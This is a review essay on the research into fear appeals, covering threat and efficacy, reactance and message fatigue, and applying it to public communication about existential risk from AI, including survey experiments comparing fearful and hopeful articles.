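Take a gardener who has not had a tetanus injection for 20 years and picks up a leaflet about the disease.

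| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | What she believes | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Hardly anyone gets tetanus, and the injection probably does nothing. | She ignores the leaflet. |
| Low | High | The injection works and the clinic is close, but hardly anyone gets tetanus. | She has little reason to go, though she might accept an injection if a nurse offered one. |
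| High | High | A dirty cut could kill her, and the clinic can prevent that this week. | She books an injection (danger control). |
| High | Low | A dirty cut could kill her, and the injection probably does nothing. | She throws the leaflet away and tells herself that gardeners have always had cuts (fear control). |

A more frightening leaflet might persuade someone to get an injection if she trusts it and has just been putting it off. But the leaflet can backfire if she thinks the injection is useless, because it only gives her more fear to get rid of.

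The model has a weakness as a scientific theory. It predicts that people switch to fear control when the threat outweighs their sense of efficacy, but it gives no way to calculate that point in advance. If a message fails, a researcher can always say afterwards that efficacy was too low. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) cites a review by Paul Mongeau, who concluded that no explanation of fear appeals, including Witte's, fits all the evidence.

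### The tetanus study

The best-known experiment on what a message should include besides fear is older than Witte's model. In 1965 Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave final-year students at Yale a booklet about tetanus. Some got a frightening version with vivid pictures and others got a milder one. Both versions recommended an injection, which the university health service gave for free.

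Some of the students also received a specific plan, which included a campus map with the health service marked on it and a request to look over their week and choose a time to go. The map can't have given them much new information, since students in their last year knew the campus well.

The frightening booklet made students more likely to say they intended to get the injection, but it made little difference to how many did. Adding the plan to a booklet made a large difference. Eight of the 29 students who received both (28%) got the injection, compared with one of the 30 (3%) who received only a booklet. None of the students who received only the plan got it.

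These results suggest that the students needed both a reason to go and a definite time and place, and that a mild warning gave them enough reason. The numbers are very small, but a gap as large as one in 30 against eight in 29 would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. The researchers also counted injections instead of relying on what students said, which few later studies have done.

### What the meta-analyses found

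Witte and Mike Allen published an influential meta-analysis of fear appeals in 2000, which averaged the results of many experiments and gave more weight to the larger ones. They found that people were more likely to follow a message if it said that the recommended action worked or that they could manage it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, convert these results to standardised differences. For behaviour, d was 0.26 for statements that the action worked (12 studies) and 0.25 for statements that people could do it (11 studies). Witte and Allen recommended fear appeals but warned that they may backfire with people who don't believe they can avert the threat.

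*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one, a neutral one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together was d = 0.29 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

The messages frightened people much more than they persuaded them. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, it rose by one standard deviation (d = 1.00), more than three times the average effect on persuasion (d = 0.29). Results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so that average does not reliably predict the effect of any particular campaign.

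Tannenbaum and colleagues identified several things that made fear appeals work better:

- The message said that the recommended action works or that people can do it.
- It presented the harm as both severe and likely to affect the reader.
- It asked for something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, instead of something they have to repeat, such as exercise.
- The audience included more women.

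The advantage of one-time actions is bad news for anyone who hopes that a frightening talk will start months of study or campaigning.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for any of terror management theory's predictions about fear appeals, although 89 of their samples had received messages that used the word "death". According to the theory, reminders of death make people protect their self-esteem, so a message that mentions death should do badly, for example, when it asks them to give up something they are proud of. Tannenbaum and colleagues' result is some evidence against the view, held by Trippenbach and colleagues among others, that warnings of extinction fail partly because people avoid thinking about death. The evidence is only indirect, because the health messages were about the reader's own death, which the reader could usually do something to prevent.

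Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether a message can be too frightening, using the 21 samples in which researchers compared at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did about as well as the moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), which supports neither Janis's prediction that strong fear backfires nor the belief that more fear is always better. The margin of error is wide, from −0.34 to 0.24. One of the 21 results is an extreme outlier at −2.58, but leaving it out moves the simple average only from −0.06 to +0.06.

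Comparing groups of people may also miss what happens within one person. In a study of meningitis vaccination that Limbu and Huhmann describe, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tracked people's fear over time. A rise in fear followed by a fall predicted whether people intended to check their vaccination status, and whether they did. This fits the drive theory's idea that people act on advice when it relieves their fear.

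Bigsby and Albarracín examined what messages say about the recommended action, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. The overall effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.31. It was 0.35 when the message said the action works and 0.18 when it did not mention this. Telling people they could take the action made no clear difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). In Witte's model, people need to believe both things, so this result counts against the usual advice to include both statements.

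People's confidence may still matter. Most health messages ask for things that readers already know how to do, and a statement like "it's easy" may not change how able they feel. Only one study in the collection varied the two kinds of statement independently and measured intentions or behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín also class practical instructions as self-efficacy information, and the plan in the tetanus study is an example of how much such instructions can matter.

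The average effect varied widely with the subject of the message. It was 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight, but 0.27 for smoking, 0.13 for driving and 0.06 for the environment and society. One possible reason is that a person can have a mole checked but cannot clean up a river alone. Existential risk from AI is more like an environmental problem in how little one person can do about it, so the overall average of 0.31 probably overstates how well fear appeals about it would work.

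### Does fear help when people see no remedy?

The central dispute is over how fear appeals affect people with low efficacy. Witte's model predicts that frightening them does no good and may do harm. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were less effective without a statement about efficacy, but found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, argued that most experiments cannot settle the question because they vary only the threat. To show that the effect of fear depends on efficacy, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment. Suppose they give smokers one of four leaflets. Among those whose leaflet describes an effective treatment, 10% quit after a mild version and 16% after a frightening one. Among those whose leaflet offers no treatment, 8% quit after either version. The interaction is the difference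 between the two effects of fear:

interaction = (16 − 10) − (8 − 8) = 6 percentage points

A study that averaged over both kinds of leaflet would find that fear raises quitting by 3 points, which is wrong for both groups.

Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and six qualified. Raising either threat or efficacy changed behaviour only when the other was high, and raising efficacy had the larger effect (d = 0.71, compared with 0.31 for threat). Bigsby and Albarracín similarly found, in 19 comparisons between frightening messages, that positive efficacy information raised intentions and behaviour by about 0.8. In some of those comparisons, however, the other message said that the remedy was difficult or ineffective, which would make the difference larger.

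In a 2018 article subtitled "the false belief in fear appeals", Gerjo Kok and colleagues, including Peters and Ruiter, went further. They argued that campaigns seldom meet the conditions under which fear helps, and that health workers use it mainly because it seems obvious that scaring people will change them. Simpson similarly objects that Tannenbaum and colleagues compared frightening messages with less frightening ones, and not with other methods such as building people's confidence. This is a fair objection, and it matters to anyone choosing between methods. Simpson also objects that they combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour without reporting behaviour separately, but they did analyse the three separately in an appendix, and they say the results were consistent with the combined ones.

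Kok's article drew at least seven published commentaries. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* (Teye-Kwadjo, 2022) presents four papers from the exchange as independent support for Kok, but Kok's own team wrote one of them. Several of the other commentators disagreed with him. Ron Borland titled his reply "Misinterpreting theory and ignoring evidence". Benjamin White and Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, argued that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Noel Brewer, Marissa Hall and Seth Noar defended picture warnings on cigarette packs, saying they lead more smokers to quit.

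Both camps agree fear can help when people believe in the remedy. Peters and colleagues found an effect of 0.31 on behaviour in that case. For messages that included a statement about efficacy, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined, as Bigsby and Albarracín report. The camps disagree about what fear does when efficacy is low, and about which studies can settle the question. Kok's side accepts only experiments that vary threat and efficacy together and measure behaviour, which leaves six studies, too few to rule out a small benefit. The other side accepts many more experiments, most of which did not vary efficacy.

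Individual experiments can support either view of whether a threat's effect depends on efficacy, as two from the data that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected show. Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella showed antismoking messages to smokers and found that a stronger threat had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux tried to persuade women to exercise and found that a warning about their own risk had a very large effect without any efficacy statement (1.42), slightly larger than with both kinds of efficacy statement (1.22). Each comparison included only 40 women, so the difference between the two effects means little, but the warning clearly worked without an efficacy statement.

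The results may be compatible, because an audience can have a sense of efficacy even when the message leaves it out. Witte and Allen pointed out that people who hear nothing about the remedy fall back on what they already believe. Most women know that exercise is good for the heart and that they could take a walk, whereas many smokers have tried to quit and failed. A warning can leave out the remedy if people already know one they believe they can carry out, but few people who hear a warning about AI do.

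Adding a remedy does not always help. Moussaoui and colleagues tested a Red Cross online course on preventing conditions such as heart disease and diabetes with 230 people, most of them in Mexico. Some saw only videos about the risks, and others also received advice on changing their habits, either before or after the videos. Perceived threat, perceived efficacy, defensive reactions and intentions did not differ significantly between the three groups. With 67 to 84 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

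### Reactance

People also reject messages because they feel pushed. Jack Brehm described this response, reactance, in 1966. When people believe they are free to do something and someone tries to stop them, they become angry and want to do it more. They may argue with the message, think worse of its sender or do what it warns against. A message can provoke reactance without frightening anyone, for instance by telling people they must sign a petition today.

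Fear researchers often treat reactance, the resentment people feel at being told what to do, as a form of fear control. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, which reports a trial of interactive stories about heavy drinking, does so when it describes Witte's model. The two overlap, since someone who is both frightened and pushed may respond with anger, but they need different solutions. People who deny a danger because it seems hopeless need a remedy that works. Those who resent being told what to do may resent an effective remedy as much as an ineffective one, and will probably respond better to reasons and a choice of actions than to an order.

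A message can provoke reactance and still work. In a four-country study of cigarette warning labels described by Moussaoui and colleagues, smokers with stronger reactance were slightly more likely to try to quit. People who argue with a label have at least noticed it, and they may be the ones it worries most. But in one of the experiments that Limbu and Huhmann reviewed, frightening social media posts in favour of vaccination hardened some people's opposition and were less likely to be shared.

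A New Zealand campaign against drunk driving shows that a warning can fail to influence the people it is meant for. Simpson reports that fatal crashes fell among women aged 15 to 34 and men aged 35 to 54, but not among young men, the main target. Reactance is one possible explanation. Another, from terror management theory, is that young men who are proud of their driving may defend that pride when an advertisement threatens them with death. Accident figures alone cannot show which explanation is right, or how much of the fall in the other groups was due to the campaign.

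### The gap between attitudes and behaviour

Most experiments measure only attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. Limbu and Huhmann reviewed 54 articles on fear appeals for vaccination. Nine of the 13 studies that measured attitudes to vaccination (69%) found a significant effect. Of the 38 that measured intentions, 18 (47%) found that fear appeals raised them, and four others found a negligible or negative effect. Only one of the 54 articles measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, by Ryoko Sato and Yoshito Takasaki, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get the vaccine than people who saw a version without the fear appeal.

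Counting significant results is crude because a small study can easily miss a real effect. More than half of the articles also relied on theories of framing, and many compared a message about the harm of refusing a vaccine with one about the benefits of having it. If both messages work equally well, the comparison shows no difference, even though either might work much better than no message.

Research on driving shows the same gap more clearly. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments involving 3,044 people. The messages frightened people a great deal (r = 0.64, d ≈ 1.7) but had almost no effect on driving (r = 0.03, d ≈ 0.06). Even here, "driving" mostly meant what people said they would do, although some studies used a simulator or a video test of how fast people chose to go.

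A rough calculation shows why effects on behaviour are so hard to find. Limbu and Huhmann cite a meta-analysis in which intentions and behaviour had a correlation of 0.46. Suppose a fear appeal raises intentions by 0.3 standard deviations and affects behaviour only by changing intentions. The expected effect on behaviour is then:

0.3 × 0.46 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations

A researcher needs about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The vaccination studies averaged about 515 people each, across all groups.

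## Fear and hope in messages about AI

Most research on fear appeals concerns remedies that people can use alone, such as quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. However, no individual can make AI safe, and giving up chatbots would not protect anyone from a system that somebody else builds. People who warn about AI therefore have to recommend something that works only if many others join in.

### A remedy that depends on other people

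For AI, response efficacy is the belief that a law, a treaty or a campaign would make a catastrophe less likely. This belief is harder to establish than trust in a vaccine. People can learn from a doctor or their family that vaccines work, but nobody has yet seen a treaty restrain advanced AI.

Self-efficacy, the belief that one can take an action, is easier to encourage because almost anyone can sign a petition, but one signature achieves very little. Collective efficacy, the belief that people can succeed by acting together, matters more. *Has the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened confidence in managing the climate crisis?* notes that climate researchers also study participatory efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution helps the group succeed. Someone can be sure that a million letters would persuade Congress and also be sure that their own letter would make no difference.

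A woman deciding whether to write one of those letters has to believe several things in a row. Suppose she sees an 80% chance that enough people will write, then a 50% chance that Congress will pass a law, a 50% chance that the law will work in America and a 50% chance that other countries will follow. Her estimate of the campaign's chance of success is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

Each of her doubts is moderate, but together they leave a 10% chance. She also hasn't yet considered how much difference her own letter would make. The Yale students in the tetanus study only had to trust the injection and find time to get it.

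Believing in collective action may not make people less afraid. In *What motivates people to defend science*, a study of the 2017 March for Science, people who felt more able to take part in advocacy felt less fear, but those who thought advocacy would work if many others joined in felt more fear and anger. The researchers suggest that people feel less in control when success depends on others who may not turn up. These are correlations, so it could also be that fear leads people to put more faith in collective action.

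How readily worry leads to action seems to depend on what people expect the action to achieve. *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change* found this for saving energy at home. For AI, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed survey answers and found that people's views on whether current European rules go far enough were among the best predictors of whether they wanted legal requirements. Political ideology had little direct influence. Campaigners may therefore need to explain what the current rules leave out, as well as why AI is dangerous.

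### An experiment with fearful and hopeful articles

Johanna Roniger compared fear and hope in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article, a hopeful article, a mixed article or nothing. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article added nothing more, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope.

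The fearful article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of people who read the fearful article chose 7, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. Readers of the fearful article were also only a third as likely to choose 1 as those who read nothing.

Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which weakened its effect. In invented numbers, if the fear it aroused added 0.8 points to perceived risk and the loss of credibility took away 0.2, the net effect would be:

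0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points

A writer who could arouse the same fear without losing credibility would gain the full 0.8.

The result for regulation was different. Roniger asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulates AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The hopeful article had the highest average, and according to an automatic summary of Roniger's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, hope creates greater support for regulation. However, if each group had about 300 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so hope may have a small advantage or none.

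People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article seems to have made up for arousing less fear by persuading readers that regulation would work and by being more credible. This fits the idea that people need to believe in a remedy, but it also suggests that the benefit came from the information about the remedy rather than the feeling of hope.

The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did. Support was higher among people who felt afraid and lower among people who felt hopeful. One possible reason is that people can support a pause just because continuing seems dangerous, whereas supporting an agency requires some confidence that its officials are competent. The hopeful article may also have led readers to think that capable people already had the problem under control.

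Roniger finally asked whether people intended to learn more about AI risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. Both the fearful and the hopeful article increased these intentions slightly. People who felt more fear or more hope also reported stronger intentions, so arousing some emotion may matter more for these intentions than whether it is fear or hope. She did not check whether anyone followed through.

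The study has serious limits. It is an unpublished dissertation, and Roniger says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also wrote only one article for each emotional tone and acknowledges that the articles differed in other ways, so a better-written fearful article might have done better on every question.

To deal with this, Roniger asked readers what they had felt and used their answers in the analysis. Those answers are less helpful than they might seem, because she randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings. Someone who already distrusted AI would probably feel more fear while reading and be more willing to support a pause, even if the fear itself had no effect. Roniger declines to make firm recommendations based on this study.

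### Warnings and confidence in safety testing

A warning can also weaken people's faith in a remedy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans about AI before and after they read a packet of articles. Of the participants, 97 read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compares the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, this group viewed AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that testing could make AI systems safe.

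Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data would be if opinions had changed than if they had not. It was about 37 for safety testing and about 147,000 for AI's effect on society. These figures measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The result on loss of human control, the subject closest to existential risk, was inconclusive. On whether AI will replace human workers, the evidence favoured little or no change.

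The researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers. This matters most for the result on testing, because people answered different questions about testing before and after reading the articles, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the second set made testing sound harder, confidence would have fallen even without the articles. The result on AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem, because people answered the same question both times.

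If the fall in confidence is real, its implications depend on what campaigners propose. Those who want compulsory testing would be frightening people while weakening their belief in the proposal, whereas doubt about testing is part of the argument for a halt.

The study's main experiment, with the other 718 people, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. They read neutral articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest videos and products. Some versions said that nobody understands how the models "think", while others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A campaigner probably gains or loses little by writing that an AI "wants" something, at least over a single reading.

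### Early tests of news items

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that informs the public about existential risks, ran one of the first studies of AI warnings. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the study's ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants answered the same questions before and after seeing a real news item, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning or a Vox article.

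Georgiadis measured awareness in two ways. She asked people to list and rank events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted them as more aware if they moved AI up the list or added it. On average 40% did so, from 26% to 64% depending on the video or article. She also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction in that time. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles.

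The first measure partly tests memory. People who have just watched a video about AI destroying humanity will naturally think of AI when asked what could destroy humanity, whether or not they believe the video. The estimates of likelihood are better evidence of belief, but the study had no comparison group.

According to a comment on *Paper Summary*, awareness of AI risk was worth measuring in early 2023, when more than 90% of people did not mention AI or robots among the three most likely causes of extinction.

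Later before-and-after studies also lack a comparison group. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that concern rose among 1,794 people whichever of several short stories they read. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people at the Harvard event who raised their estimate of the risk also tended to become more confident in it (a correlation of 0.29). The researchers take this as a sign that these people had really changed their minds, but the correlation is modest, and people who were just being polite to the speakers might have raised both answers too.

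### What gloomy messages do in climate research

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than smoking is, but it is much more familiar than AI. In the largest experiment on climate messages, average belief in climate change was already about 86 on a 0-to-100 scale, so the researchers were mostly addressing people who accepted the danger.

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A comparison group read a passage from a literary text. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, their support for climate policies and their willingness to share a climate fact on social media.

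Finally, participants could do a tedious task to have real trees planted. They searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight. This measured effort directly, which few studies of climate messages do.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach. A different approach raised belief the most, but by only 2.3%. On average, none of the 11 approaches lowered support for climate policies, but the gloomy message lowered it among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. It also reduced the number of trees people planted. An experiment that measured only sharing would have missed these negative effects.

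Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the fall in tree planting. One is that participants may have had limited time for the survey, and the approaches that reduced planting also took the longest. When the researchers adjusted for this, five approaches increased planting, but the gloomy message did not. The other explanation is that people who have just read about a global disaster may feel helpless and think a few trees are pointless.

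A third possibility is that people who had agreed to share a post felt they had done their part. The data count against this, because people who were willing to share also planted more trees, whichever message they had seen.

The experiment doesn't establish the helplessness explanation, which is the most worrying one for AI campaigners because an individual's contribution to their cause can seem even smaller. Half the participants completed all eight pages, so a fall in effort was easier to detect than a rise. A ten-second task, such as signing a petition, might have given a different result.

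A later experiment was more favourable to fear. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 Americans. It asked about seven individual actions, such as eating vegan meals, and five collective ones, such as volunteering. Some participants imagined and wrote about a bad future that could follow if people failed to deal with climate change. Others imagined a good future that action could bring. In both cases, the main character was either the participant or an invented person.

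Sinclair and colleagues found that people's intentions to act rose most when they imagined themselves in a bad future, which also made them more afraid and angry. Imagining a bad future for someone else also raised intentions, but imagining a good future, whether for themselves or someone else, was not among the six approaches that clearly did. This is evidence against the common advice to give people a positive vision, though the study measured only what people said they would do.

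The experiment also measured collective response efficacy, which is how much people thought each action would help if many people did it. Telling people how far each action reduces emissions raised these ratings but not their intentions to act. Imagining themselves in the bad future raised their intentions without changing the ratings. In this experiment, people did not need to become more confident that the actions would help before fear could motivate them. They may have been confident enough already, since most people have heard that driving or flying less helps.

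Asking participants to write a letter to a child they were close to, for the child to read as an adult, avoided some of these trade-offs. It made them angrier but also more hopeful and determined, and it raised their intentions to act and their ratings of how much action would help. In the experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, the same exercise raised support for climate policies more than any other, by 2.6%, and worked on nearly everyone except the most sceptical. But it also reduced tree planting in that experiment, so evoking a mixture of emotions does not guarantee that people will make an effort.

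### Do frightening messages spread?

Researchers disagree about whether fear makes people pass a message on. *Sharing health risk messages on social media* (2020) reports an experiment in which 214 Americans were more willing to share a health warning when it described a greater threat and when it made them more afraid. This supports the result on climate. But Cheung-Blunden and Zhou found in *When Fear Backfires* (2025) that emotional wording reduced online sharing of threatening messages.

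These results may not conflict. A message can describe a serious threat in calm language, so the size of the threat and the emotion in the wording could have opposite effects. The studies also measured different things. In both the 2020 study and the one by Vlasceanu and colleagues, participants said whether they would share something, but Cheung-Blunden and Zhou found that intentions and behaviour did not match.

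People may also distrust a speaker who sounds upset. Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* describes six experiments by the political scientist Talbot Andrews with nearly 6,400 people. Participants saw simulated news reports, text messages and TikTok posts in which someone expressed fear or sadness about climate change. They doubted that the emotion was sincere and liked the speaker less, though they did not care less about climate change. A campaigner could therefore describe an alarming danger without expressing fear.

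Communicators can also encourage sharing without frightening language. Sinclair and colleagues asked some people to write a short comment on why a climate headline mattered to someone they knew. This raised willingness to share the headlines by 16%, slightly more than the gloomy message did in the earlier experiment, and did not reduce intentions to act.

### Moving from fear to hope

If fear gets attention and hope keeps people from giving up, a message could start with fear and then move to hope. Robin Nabi and Melanie Green call the change of feeling during a message "emotional flow". The idea resembles the old drive theory of fear, but it gives hope a larger role.

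*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* reviews several studies that favor pairing fear with hope. Alam and So argue that messages moving from fear to reassurance are more persuasive than messages that use only fear. Peinado and Nabi found that messages with a hopeful ending left people more confident that they could act, more intent on acting and more eager to talk about the subject than messages that stayed frightening. Carcioppolo and colleagues found that messages worked best on young women when they gave equal space to the threat and the remedy.

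The new experiment in the same article did not confirm this. Carolyn Lin and Christopher Hominski showed 440 American students one of three messages about HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. One contained only the facts, another added a threat, and the third added a threat followed by hope. Among the unvaccinated students, intentions to get the vaccine did not differ significantly between the three versions. Emotional responses did not differ significantly across all the students either. If the hopeful ending did not change how people felt, the experiment can't show what a change from fear to hope would do.

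Roniger's mixed article is a more direct test for AI. It raised perceived risk less than the fearful article did, and it was not clearly better than the fearful or hopeful article at increasing support for regulation. She also reports that readers of the fearful and hopeful articles had stronger intentions to learn more or start a conversation, but readers of the mixed one did not. One article is too little evidence to reject the approach, but it gives no reason to think that a hopeful ending automatically improves a warning.

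The content of a message's ending probably matters more than its tone. "Researchers are making good progress" is hopeful, but it gives the reader nothing to do and may suggest that the danger is smaller than it seemed. "This bill would require independent tests, and the committee votes in March" is less cheerful, but it names a remedy and a time when public support could matter. No experiment has yet compared endings like these in messages about AI. Such an experiment would help separate the feeling of hope from the belief that a remedy works, which Roniger's hopeful article combined.

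### Is it right to frighten people?

Even a warning that works may do harm. In the comments on *Paper Summary*, someone planning a similar project objected to counting it as a success when more people have "a new nightmare to stress them out". Georgiadis's measures don't distinguish people who leave the survey terrified and helpless from those who leave it informed and determined.

Someone from the Existential Risk Observatory replied that a talk by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, had at times caused them stress and negative feelings. But it had also led them to work they found meaningful, and they had never regretted hearing it. They knew nobody who regretted hearing about climate change in the 1990s, and many people who would be angry if someone had deliberately kept it from them. They argued that people have a right to know, and that nobody should decide for others what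 is good for them to know.

The argument that people have a right to know is strong. Concealing a danger from adults because it might upset them treats them like children and prevents them from taking it into account when they vote, choose a career or plan their lives. The personal testimony is weaker evidence, because people whose distress led them to satisfying work in AI safety are more likely to be answering comments on a forum than people who lay awake and found nothing to do.

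Messages about AI risk also differ from health campaigns in who benefits. A smoker who quits after seeing a frightening advertisement gets a longer life in return for the fear. Someone frightened about AI bears the distress personally, but any benefit from their petition or vote is spread over everyone and may never come. The same is true of warnings about war or climate change, which few people think should be withheld. Still, it means a campaigner can't justify frightening people just by saying it is for their own good.

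A right to know also doesn't settle how vivid a warning should be. Telling adults that many researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, and why, respects that right. Adding a description of their children dying, because it tests well with audiences, doesn't help them judge how likely the danger is. A reasonable standard is that a message should arouse fear in proportion to the evidence and give reasons that readers can check. Students need more care than people browsing online, because they can't easily leave a classroom and may take a teacher's estimate as fact.

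Some advocates think the main fault of frightening messages is defeatism. *defeatism as disempowerment*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that fear-based approaches take the risks seriously. It argues that people who warn about AI should still speak in ways that build collective action, because companies will not correct themselves without public pressure and regulation. This is good advice for anyone who thinks the danger is avoidable. It is harder to follow for someone who believes the chances of avoiding it are poor, because feigning optimism would be deceptive. They can still say how poor they think the chances are and what would improve them.

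Nobody knows how much lasting distress these messages cause. The person from the Observatory had not heard of anyone who was very stressed after its surveys, but people who take an anonymous survey rarely contact the researchers afterwards to report distress. Roniger, Georgiadis, and Hou and colleagues all questioned people in a single session. Researchers could survey the same people again a few weeks later and ask about their anxiety and sleep as well as their opinions, and whether they wish they had never read the message.

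## What repetition does: message fatigue and avoidance

Most of the experiments described so far tested a message in a single session, but campaigns repeat their messages, partly because most people miss any given one. *Examining the Relationship Between Message Repetition, Message Fatigue, Psychological Reactance* (Thomas, 2023) summarizes the standard theory of repetition. According to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, repetition helps at first, then stops helping, and finally bores or irritates people. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty found this pattern in two experiments, in which people agreed with a message more after the first few repetitions and less after further ones.

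Researchers now study the last stage as message fatigue, which is weariness from long exposure to similar messages on one subject.

### How researchers measure fatigue

Researchers usually measure message fatigue with a 17-item scale that So, Kim and Cohen published in 2017. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The statements cover four aspects of fatigue, and the examples below come from Thomas's version about breast cancer.

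| Aspect | Meaning | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | The person has heard about the subject more than they want to. | There are simply too many health messages about breast cancer nowadays. |
| Redundancy | The messages repeat one another. | Messages about breast cancer are all beginning to sound the same to me. |
| Exhaustion | Hearing about the subject wears the person out. | I am burned out from hearing that breast cancer is a serious problem. |
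| Tedium | The messages are dull. | Health messages about breast cancer are boring. |

None of the 17 statements is about how many messages a person has received. Thomas describes a study by Jiyeon So and Lucy Popova in which smokers were more tired of antismoking messages than non-smokers, even when both groups had received the same number. A high score may therefore mean that someone dislikes the advice, not only that they have heard it too often.

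Researchers also disagree about whether the scale measures one thing or several. *Revisiting the Psychometric Properties of the Message Fatigue Scale* (2025) found strong evidence for a single dimension. But Wang (2025), in *Towards a foundational understanding of message fatigue*, found that people who thought they had seen more repetition scored higher on the cognitive side of fatigue, and found no direct effect on the emotional side. If so, people can recognise a message as familiar without being tired of it, and a single average score would not show the difference.

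### Resistance and inattention

Fatigue can weaken a message in two ways. People may resist it because yet another message feels like pressure and provokes reactance, or they may stop paying attention. A student who hears the same talk about AI for the fourth time might argue with the speaker or look at their phone.

Kim and So tested whether message fatigue leads to inattention and reactance in 312 overweight or obese American adults. They measured how tired people already were of anti-obesity messages, showed them another one and asked whether they intended to adopt four habits, such as using smaller plates. People who were more tired paid less attention, and inattention was associated with weaker intentions for all four habits. More tired people also showed more reactance, but reactance was associated with a weaker intention for only one habit. Inattention seems to have weakened intentions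 more than reactance did, and it is harder for campaigners to notice because people who lose interest rarely complain.

But Kim and So could not randomly assign people to be tired of the subject. Someone who had no wish to lose weight might have been both tired of hearing about it and uninterested in the new message.

More studies have found resistance, perhaps because more researchers have looked for it. *No more messages* (2025), a review of 35 studies of health messages, found that reactance theory was the most common framework and cites seven studies that linked fatigue to reactance. In *Unintended Effects of Risk Communication*, a survey of 507 Italian adults, people who were more tired of health messages showed more reactance, and their lower trust in government health information partly accounted for this.

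Fatigue usually accompanies weaker persuasion. *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024) combined 18 results from 24,236 people and found an average correlation of −0.25 between fatigue and persuasion, so fatigue accounts for about 6% of the variation in how people responded to the messages. The correlation differed considerably between studies, and the researchers could not explain most of these differences.

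### Does repetition cause fatigue?

Most of this evidence comes from surveys that people answered only once. Such surveys can show that people who report seeing more messages are more tired of them, but not that the messages caused the fatigue.

Distrust can make people both more tired of vaccine messages and more likely to overestimate how many they received. Suppose 200 people each receive ten messages about a vaccine. Half of them distrust vaccines, find the messages annoying, remember getting about 12 and have an average fatigue of 5 out of 7. The other half hardly notice the messages, remember about eight and have an average fatigue of 3. A survey would find that people who report more messages also report more fatigue, although everyone received the same number.

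Surveying the same people twice lets researchers check whether exposure predicts later fatigue. Li and Shen (2026), in *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*, surveyed 601 American adults about messages on COVID-19 and influenza vaccines, then surveyed 305 of them again. In the second survey, people who reported more exposure were more tired of the messages. But people who had reported more exposure in the first survey were less tired in the second. The second survey alone would have looked like evidence that repetition tires people out.

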